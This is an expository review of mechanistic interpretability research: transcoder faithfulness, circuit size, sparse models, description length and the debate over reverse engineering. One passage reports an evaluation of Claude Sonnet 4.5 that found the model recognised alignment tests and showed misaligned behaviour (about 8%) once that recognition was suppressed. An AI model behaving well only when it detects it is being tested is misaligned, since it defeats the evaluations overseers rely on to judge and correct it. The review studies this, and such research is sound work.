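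However, the single-layer graph for this prompt also contains an interaction. The Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other in later layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model really works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here. The replacement score would not reveal the problem, since a path that avoids error nodes raises the score whether or not it skips a step.

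*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that CLT training encourages such shortcuts. Its main evidence is a hand-built network with four inputs, each +1 or −1, that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. The forum version of the paper gives the details. The first layer works out the two XORs:

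```
e = ReLU(a − b − 1)    f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)    h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so exactly one of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 if a and b are equal. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four inputs that make the whole expression true and four more for cases where an XOR is false. These features wrote the final answer directly, so a graph built from this CLT would show one step where the network takes two. A single-layer transcoder trained on the same network did learn the second step.

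The shortcut adds little to the sparsity penalty because the penalty depends on the length of a feature's full output vector. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, its full vector is twice as long as if it wrote to one, because lengths combine as the square root of a sum of squares. Four separate features, one per layer, would have four times the total length. The tanh in the sparsity loss further reduces the penalty for the extra layers, since it levels off for a strongly active feature.

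The evidence from language models is less direct. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained together had similar numbers in every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output came from the first two layers. But a CLT that correctly merged repeated features would also move features towards the early layers, so neither result shows whether the CLT merged features correctly or skipped a step.

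The two kinds of transcoder can give different explanations of the same answer. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The single-layer graph combines features for forms of the word "sell" with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. When the researchers applied a moderate negative change to the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and the same change had a similar effect on an invented licence. They found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph, which consists mostly of early features tied to particular tokens and looks like pure memorisation.

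The researchers concede that the CLT could still be right about this prompt, since nobody knows the model's true mechanism and the extra structure might be an artifact of the single-layer transcoders. Readers of the forum version objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy example hadn't tested. The researchers replied that two mechanisms can give the same output on every input and still differ, so they want more from an explanation than correct predictions. Readers also objected that the CLT may only have missed one feature in the licence example. The researchers answered that the training encourages the CLT to miss such features, and said they were working on more cases.

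They propose penalising a feature separately for each layer it writes to, or limiting features to a few neighbouring layers, but had tested neither. A commenter who had tried something close to the first proposal on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

### Features that switch on and off

A graph can also mispredict an intervention because it contains only the features active on the original prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how much this matters for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features, and an attribution graph assumes that the same 16 stay active after an intervention.

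Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two features with the highest scores, and the top three scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score by 0.2 and leaves the others alone. The graph predicts that the second feature's activation falls from 3 to 2.8. But the third feature now outscores the second, so the second feature's activation falls to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. The graph predicted the scores correctly but missed almost the entire change in activations.

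Across five pairs of public autoencoders on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in activations.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including the inactive ones, and selects the top features again. It predicts the next layer's activations much better, but not the model's output. The table shows results for one pair of autoencoders on Pythia-70M. The second row comes from a task in which the model must choose a verb form that agrees with the subject.

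| Predicted quantity | Attribution graph | Margin graph | Predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the next layer (median relative error) | 0.739 | 0.121 | 1 |
| Logit difference between verb forms (mean absolute error) | 0.146 | 0.285 | 0.237 |

The second row is surprising because the margin graph is more accurate about the features, yet it does worse than predicting no change. Li traces this to the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction jumps but the model's own activation changes less, so the unreconstructed part shifts in the opposite direction. The test inserted the new features but kept the old unreconstructed part, which left the jump uncorrected. Much of the switching therefore seems to reflect how the autoencoder divides up an activation rather than a large change in the model.

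The problem also depends on the type of autoencoder. The attribution graph's median error was only 0.075 with an autoencoder that keeps every feature with a positive score, because a feature that switches on rises from zero instead of jumping. JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues use, produces a jump at each feature's threshold, but its features don't compete for a fixed number of places. Li didn't test JumpReLU features or transcoders, so the size of the problem in published attribution graphs is unknown. If it is large, a graph would have to include many of the inactive features that are close to their thresholds to predict which features an intervention switches on.

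### Several explanations for one network

Even perfect results on perturbation tests may not identify a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is.

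Méloux and colleagues tested whether a network implements an algorithm by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the outputs. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly in the same network, each at several places. When they started from circuits instead, they found many that reproduced the network's behaviour exactly, and more than one consistent interpretation of what a given circuit computed. The number of steps in an explanation can therefore depend on which valid explanation a researcher finds.

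They discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict or control the model. By that standard, a graph that predicts effects a few layers ahead is useful for those layers, even if another graph would predict them equally well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defends non-uniqueness more strongly. An interpretation describes a circuit at a chosen level of detail, so changing the level must change the interpretation. At the most detailed level, the interpretation is the circuit itself, which is perfectly accurate but not helpful.

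This second reply doesn't cover all of Méloux and colleagues' cases. Even with the behaviour and the kind of explanation fixed, they found explanations that contradict each other about the steps in between. How often this happens in language models is less clear, because nobody can list all the candidate explanations. A larger network has more places where an explanation could match by accident, but its behaviour on varied text also gives researchers more ways to rule out such a match.

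Some of the disagreement between attribution graphs comes from the features. Li trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, and rewrote the features of one as combinations of the features of another. Using all of the second autoencoder's features reproduced 85% of the first's graph, measured by squared edge weights, but using only its active features reproduced 47%. Adding the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop. Two graphs of one prompt can therefore look quite different because slightly different features passed the cutoff, even when most of the underlying connections are the same.

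## Smaller circuits from other units and other training

To get a smaller circuit, researchers can describe the same model in different units or change the model. Some have trained small language models whose parts have few connections or are rarely active. Others have retrained existing models so that a behaviour depends on fewer parts. The resulting circuits can have fewer than ten edges, but they describe the changed model, which may not work like the original.

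### Transcoders and neurons in the same model

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLT features, single-layer transcoder features and the model's own MLP neurons as nodes in their 18-layer model, 18L. They set neuron activations below a threshold to zero and counted only the rest. They chose the threshold so that the neurons scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as the features of their smallest transcoders. The CLT did better than the single-layer transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, and both did much better than the neurons.

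In attribution graphs, the CLT's main advantage is its shorter paths. For the analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, they are 2.3 steps long instead of 3.7. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the CLT graph has a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the single-layer graph, but their completeness scores are almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

Path length alone could produce a gap of this size. In a simple chain where every node takes 20% of its input from errors, the replacement score falls to 0.61 after just over two steps. If the share is 22%, it falls to 0.37 after four. Real graphs aren't simple chains. The measured scores come from one prompt, but the CLT also had higher average scores on a larger set of prompts. Changing from single-layer to cross-layer transcoders raised the averages more than adding features did.

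Short paths are also easier to trace, because one missing link in a long chain of features stops a researcher from tracing the graph any further back. But a shorter path can leave out a real step, as the CLT graph for Copenhagen may do.

### From 1,500 neurons to 200

Before CLTs, researchers built circuits from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. It looked for the features and error terms that make the model choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", which takes "does", not "do".

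Averaged over four types of sentence, fewer than 100 of these nodes recovered most of the model's performance. With neurons as nodes, it took about 1,500 to recover half. The comparison favours the features because each error node counts as one node, however much it contains. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the circuits. They also left the model's first layers intact during the test.

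The circuit they interpreted by hand explains much less. For agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold for including a node until only 86 nodes were left to label, and this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21. In one of its two pathways, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the clause help carry this information to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb.

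In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Transluce, an AI research lab, argue that neurons had looked inefficient partly because earlier comparisons treated each coordinate of an MLP block's output as a neuron. By that point, the block's last matrix has already mixed its neurons together, so they counted the activations before this matrix instead. A nonlinear function acts on each of these activations separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons rather than with coordinates of the output.

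On the same verb task in Llama 3.1 8B, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but a better ranking method closed the gap. The earlier ranking method, like EAP-IG, used integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes and can be noisy in deep models. The new method, RelP, needs one backward pass through a simplified version of the model. For each prompt, RelP holds constant the same parts that a local replacement model does, along with part of each neuron's nonlinear function.

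With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Arora and colleagues ran these tests on the original model, so the simplification affected only which neurons they chose.

This result is compatible with the poor performance of neurons in 18L because the tests differ. The 18L test measured how well the neurons with the strongest activations reproduced the MLP outputs on varied text. The Llama test measured how well the neurons with the largest effect on one choice, such as "is" or "are", reproduced that choice alone, while all other neurons stayed at their average. A neuron that helps predict a verb of any kind matters in the 18L test but not in the Llama one. The count of 200 neurons also excludes attention heads, which ran normally.

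A circuit with few neurons may still be hard for a person to understand. On questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, Arora and his co-authors found small groups of neurons that map the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer. This shows that some neurons in a circuit can be understood, but not that a typical neuron is as easy to label as a feature.

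### Dividing up the weights

Neurons and features are both kinds of activation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the model's weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

```
W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …
```

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes one direction, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate concepts that the model stores in superposition.

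VPD trains the subcomponents so that few of them are needed on any input. The rest should be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Since nobody can test every combination, the training searches for the ones that change the output most and adjusts the subcomponents to reduce that change. This requirement is stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once, so the effect of removing a part that supports the answer can cancel the effect of removing one that opposes it.

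Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. The model needs about 205 of these, or 2%, at each token position. The 205 can't be compared directly with the 88 CLT features active per token in 18L, a different model, because they include subcomponents of the attention layers. Attention subcomponents typically span several heads, so VPD can isolate an attention behaviour that no single head performs.

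In their own comparison on this model, VPD needed fewer active units than either kind of transcoder to reach the same accuracy under standard training, and it showed less feature splitting. Whether this holds in larger models is unknown. The figure of 205 includes everything the model needs for its full output at one position, so it is not the size of a circuit for one behaviour, which would require further pruning.

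### Training a model with few connections

All these methods try to untangle a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models that should be less tangled to begin with, because most of their weights are zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the entries at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

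A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels (individual coordinates of the residual stream). Spreading one concept over many channels would use up these scarce connections, so the limit favors keeping concepts separate.

Each node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a read from or write to a single channel of the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

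To measure circuit sizes, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. For each task, they gave every node a switch. Switching a node off sets its activation at every token position to its average over the training text. They then trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible, and took the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. Before measuring the loss, they rescaled the circuit's logits, a correction they aren't sure is justified.

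On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model (one with ordinary weights) that predicted code equally well. The ratio was similar at every loss tested, so the comparison depends less on the chosen threshold than Elimadi's comparison of standard and adversarially trained GPT-2, where the curves crossed. Removing a circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

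### Closing a string

The clearest example is a circuit that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It works in three steps:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP block respond. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The head's query at the last token is practically constant, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end.
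3. A positive signal promotes a double closing mark, and a negative signal promotes a single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, all shown in the published diagram. The circuit also explains why the head attends to the opening mark, which an attribution graph does not.

The circuit's four main components are the two neurons, the head's query-key channel, and its value channel. In the full model, these four have 41 edges, 9 of which are in the circuit. A person could examine the other 32 to see what else the components do. Gao and colleagues checked how the circuit's nodes behave on ordinary code and found that some, but not all, always have the same meaning there.

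### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this signal almost uniformly over all the tokens so far, so a higher average indicates a more deeply nested list. If the average exceeds a threshold, a later head promotes two closing brackets.

This account predicts that the circuit will close a nested list with only one bracket if the list is long enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the circuit gets it wrong.

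Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse model does fail on long nested lists, and that its failures correlate with the strength of the averaged signal. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These tests are stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find it.

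The size of this circuit is harder to state. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges in the full model. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. They considered these parts redundant and compensated by strengthening two signals by hand. When they replaced the outputs of these parts with scaled versions of earlier signals, the loss on ordinary code rose about a fifth as much as when they deleted the outputs. The omitted parts therefore mostly amplify signals.

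They interpreted three circuits in detail, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. All 20 tasks are simple choices in Python, and the training text was code written by other language models. Circuits for more complex behaviour would probably be very large, because the nodes are so small.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

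### Training a model with few active neurons

Another way to make the parts of a model more specialised is to let only a few neurons be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest stay active at each token. Given short descriptions of these neurons, a language model predicted with 87% accuracy when they were active. The accuracy was 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same prediction loss, and chance is 50%.

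Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of this probability when all other neurons are set to zero. Some of its neurons respond to particular words in the prompt, some respond to the character's hunger, and some promote verbs. The search started from a small pool of at most 400 activations, since each of the 5 layers has 8 active neurons per token and the prompt has ten tokens. As with Llama, the circuit's size doesn't include attention heads.

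Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts and found that the median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach 95%. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 circuits reached 95%. Only 11 passed a removal test, which required that deleting the circuit cut the probability of the right word to at most 20% of its original value. The results for four of the prompts show how much the two tests can differ.

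| Predicted word | Neurons needed to keep 95% of the probability | Probability left after removing a 20-neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 14% |
| cry | 15 | 1% |
| mirror | 3 | 63% |
| door | 49 | 71% |

Three neurons are enough to complete "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror", but the model keeps most of its confidence in that word when 20 neurons are removed, so it evidently has other ways to produce the word. Training with few active neurons made the sufficient circuits small but did not remove this redundancy.

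Because the model's own neurons are readable, Korznikov and colleagues could also test whether other methods rediscover them. They trained a single-layer transcoder and an SAE on one MLP block, each with as many features as the block has neurons and the same limit of eight active at once. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest learned feature was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the SAE. Even the transcoder's closest features were about 45° from the real neurons, although the matched size and activity limit should have made the neurons easy to find. A graph built from these features would only roughly match the model's own units.

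### Retraining an existing model

Training a new model doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing one. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from an existing model and retrains it to perform one chosen behaviour through fewer edges. The original weights stay fixed, and only an adapter, a small set of added weights, changes. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
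2. Cut the lowest 30%, replacing their values with those from a corrupted prompt.
3. Train the adapter until the reduced graph reproduces the original model's output probabilities as closely as possible.
4. Accept the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by no more than 5% on other text. Otherwise, undo the round and try a smaller cut.

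The experiments covered four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The final circuits had on average 8.1 times fewer edges than EAP-IG circuits in the original models, and were smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model. Without retraining, the same loop gave circuits 7.4 times larger, so the reduction comes from changing the model rather than from a better search.

These counts define an edge more broadly than most earlier ones. All connections from one node to an attention block count as a single edge, which gives GPT-2 small 2,041 possible edges instead of 32,491. The accuracy test is also fairly lenient, since the right token only has to score higher than a short list of alternatives.

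Small circuits allow tests that are impossible on large ones. A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, which is few enough to run every one. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits of at most 13 edges and found that 11 had no smaller subset that met the accuracy requirement. In the worst case, the method that found the circuits had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

Retraining shrinks circuits only for the behaviour it targets. After retraining on IOI, circuits for IOI were typically 16 times smaller, while circuits for the other three tasks stayed the same size. Getting small circuits for many behaviours would require a separate adapter for each, or a method that can condense several at once.

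### Whether the small circuit explains the original

A small circuit in a changed model is direct evidence only about that model. It can suggest how the original works, but researchers then have to test that on the original.

Gao and colleagues ran one such test with the bracket circuit. They gave long nested lists to dense models of similar ability, and these models made the same mistake. Dense models may therefore also average over the context to estimate nesting depth. But other ways of counting could also fail on long lists, so the mistake doesn't establish this. It also doesn't show how many parts a dense model uses.

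They also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations at each block into those of an existing dense model and back. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

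These preliminary experiments test one channel at a time. They support the claim that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a way that the sparse model's channel can control, but they don't show that the dense model closes strings with a circuit anywhere near as small as 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Korznikov and colleagues give some reason to expect a larger circuit in a dense model. They trained a dense MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse blocks with 8,192, and it did so fairly accurately. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the associated activity in the dense block. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. So two blocks can compute nearly the same function even if only one has a short description in terms of neurons.

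Circuit Condensation is more closely tied to the original model because it starts from the original weights and trains an adapter to match the original outputs. The condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original model on about 96.5% of test examples, and nearly all of their edges also appeared in the original model's larger EAP-IG circuits. Where the original model made enough mistakes to study, the condensed circuits usually predicted those mistakes better than circuits from the original model with the same number of edges.

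Even if the outputs and edges match, the computation may differ, because the adapter can change what an edge carries. The best check is the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already described the roles of 26 heads.

| | Condensed circuit | EAP-IG circuit in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 24 | 61 |
| Heads with a role described by Wang and colleagues | 17 | 25 |
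| KL divergence from the original model | 0.056 | 0.50 |
| Answers that change as predicted when the S-inhibition signal is swapped | 93% | 73.5% |

The condensed circuit is smaller and follows the original model's output more closely, but it omits nine of the heads that Wang and colleagues described, including three of the eight backup name movers. Senthil Kumar calls it a sufficient part of the published mechanism rather than a reconstruction.

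The S-inhibition heads send later heads a signal that marks which name to avoid, so replacing it with the signal from a prompt with the other name should change the answer. As the last row of the table shows, it did so in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the full, unmodified model. This is probably because the full model has other routes to the answer that the condensed circuit lacks. An explanation of the full model has to include whatever kept the answer from changing in the remaining 35.5% of cases.

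## Whether a complete explanation could be short

A circuit with nine edges fits in a small diagram, but a complete explanation must also describe what each node does. Those descriptions can take far more space than the list of edges.

### The length of an explanation in bits

Lengths of this kind can be compared in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. Naming a circuit means picking it out from all the circuits of the same size:

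```
bits to name a circuit = log2( number of ways to choose k edges from n )
```

By this arithmetic, listing which 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges a circuit keeps takes about 6,400 bits, or 800 bytes. Listing 5,000 of Llama-3.2-1B's 386,713 edges takes about 38,500 bits, or 4.8 kilobytes. These figures don't include any explanation of what the edges do.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add up three costs:

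```
description length = wiring + what each part computes + what each part means to a person
```

The list of edges describes only how the parts are connected. A description of what the parts compute can be much longer. An attention head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, so the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 5 million. The label "copies the name it attends to" is far shorter than one head's weights, but nobody could rebuild the head from it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require the description of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, "a mathematical function" would be a valid description of every part.

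Feature labels also add to the length of an explanation. If each label has ten words, or about 60 characters at 8 bits each, the labels for a pruned graph of 470 features in Claude 3.5 Haiku would take about 226,000 bits. Specifying which 470 of the 600 million possible feature nodes are in the graph would take only about 10,000 bits. Reusing labels across prompts saves space but requires a dictionary. At the same label length, a dictionary of all 30 million features in Haiku's largest CLT would take 1.8 gigabytes.

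The three quantities also trade off against each other. Splitting a part into simpler pieces makes each piece easier to describe but adds connections between pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) gives the example of describing a network neuron by neuron, which is perfectly accurate but longer than necessary. It proposes looking for the shortest accurate description instead, following the principle of minimum description length. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the same principle to sparse autoencoders and gives several examples in which the shortest description has more intuitive features.

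A shorter description can be harder to understand if its parts match no human concept. In Gauderis and colleagues' framework, compression improves an explanation only when it saves more bits in describing the wiring and computation than it adds in describing what the parts mean. They conjecture that compression and ease of understanding go together, because the regularities that a model uses are often ones that people use too. The number of bits needed to describe the meanings depends on the reader, so the total length of an explanation has no single value.

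### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a short and faithful explanation of a large model probably doesn't exist. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and countless weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists usually study such systems through large-scale patterns. Meteorologists, for instance, don't track every molecule in the atmosphere.
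2. People often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small factors contributed. Frontier models are similarly complex, and it is only an assumption that their reasoning follows steps a person could grasp.
3. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to work with. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far simpler model could probably have done the same job.
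4. Shortening an explanation removes the exceptions. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often where the risks lie.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field has a poor record. In one of their examples, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, does a single task, and the nodes they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should put less effort into circuits and more into representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons.

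The third premise is convincing for an account of everything a model does. An explanation that let someone predict every output would amount to a compressed copy of the model, and a paragraph can't contain all the facts that a language model has memorised. A paragraph could describe how the model looks facts up. Whether that would be complete depends on whether an explanation must let someone reproduce the behaviour, as Gauderis and colleagues require, or only understand how it arises.

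The comparison with human introspection is weaker, because a driver can't inspect their own neurons, while researchers can change any activation in a model and run it again. Researchers found evidence of two separate paths in Haiku's addition even though Haiku described its own method wrongly. The first premise also isn't clearly an objection to recent circuits, because a feature is itself a pattern across many neurons.

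Researchers can sometimes predict exceptions from a short explanation. They did so for the weight-sparse model's bracket circuit, but that is one circuit in a small model trained to be easy to interpret.

### Explaining one answer at a time

A common reply is that nobody needs to explain the whole model at once. Very few features are active on any one prompt, so an explanation of one answer can be much shorter than an explanation of the model.

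A commenter on a post by Leo Gao, who co-wrote the weight-sparse study, objects that this doesn't avoid the problem. To be certain of an answer about one behaviour, a researcher has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowing the rest of the model. The commenter used to think less certain arguments would be good enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that make the right answer less likely.

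This objection is stronger for some questions than for others. An account of one run can leave out a backup head that did nothing, but predicting what the model would do after an intervention requires including that head.

Mechanisms also recur across prompts, as Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 did, so the total length of an explanation can grow much more slowly than the number of prompts it covers. It is unclear how much this reuse shortens explanations outside arithmetic, and feature splitting reduces the benefit.

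A third reply is that explanations will be incomplete, but people can still test and use them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford's website, gives several examples. The discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, led to better designs for another type of language model. The discovery of register tokens, extra tokens that a model can use for its own calculations, improved image models. Neither improvement required a complete explanation of any network.

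### Full and partial reverse engineering

Interpretability researchers disagreed openly in late 2025 about whether to keep aiming for complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team now prefers to work on tasks with a measurable result, starting with the simplest method that might work.

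Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need a circuit for this, and their method is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, so the example supports partial understanding more than circuit tracing.

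The DeepMind team also says that for much of 2024, it measured its progress on sparse autoencoders by how accurately a given number of features reconstructed a model's activations. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it tested whether classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

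In the post, the team calls near-complete reverse engineering "far out of reach" but doesn't rule it out or ask others to stop trying. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had gone further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who summarised Nanda's view to be that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

Gao defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail, including in future models that work differently. He also thinks circuits are getting simpler. Each head in the IOI circuit has 64 channels, while the weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons in total.

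Gao acknowledges that this compares a model built to be interpretable with one that wasn't. He also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. His nearer goal is a fully interpretable model comparable to GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes starting with much smaller models. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. ARC says that even these are difficult to understand fully. It argues that researchers have put too little effort into completely explaining slightly complex models, and that explaining a few hundred parameters should probably become easy before anyone can expect to explain billions.

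### Proofs as a measure of understanding

The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "full understanding" has no agreed definition. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure understanding by using an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. A good explanation should make the proof short and the bound close to the true accuracy.

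Researchers trained 151 copies of a small transformer to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP block, and on average they are right on 99.9% of inputs. The mechanism can be described in one sentence. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to.

The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, without using this mechanism. A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention head to check only sequences made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the input 7, 50, 12, 30, these include 7, 50, 7, 30 and 12, 50, 12, 30. If the model is right on every such sequence, it must also be right on 7, 50, 12, 30.

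Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace more of the calculation with approximations. Wherever the explanation doesn't cover part of the calculation, the proof has to assume the values that would lower the model's performance most. This is a much stricter test than mean ablation, which uses average values.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
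| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Also group the cases with much smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| Also simplify attention to a preference for larger numbers | 4 million | 67.5% | about 4,000 |

The counts of operations and unexplained numbers are rounded to powers of two. Checking only the simpler sequences makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. Grouping the cases makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points. The model's accuracy doesn't change, so the guarantee falls only because the shorter proofs rule out fewer possible errors.

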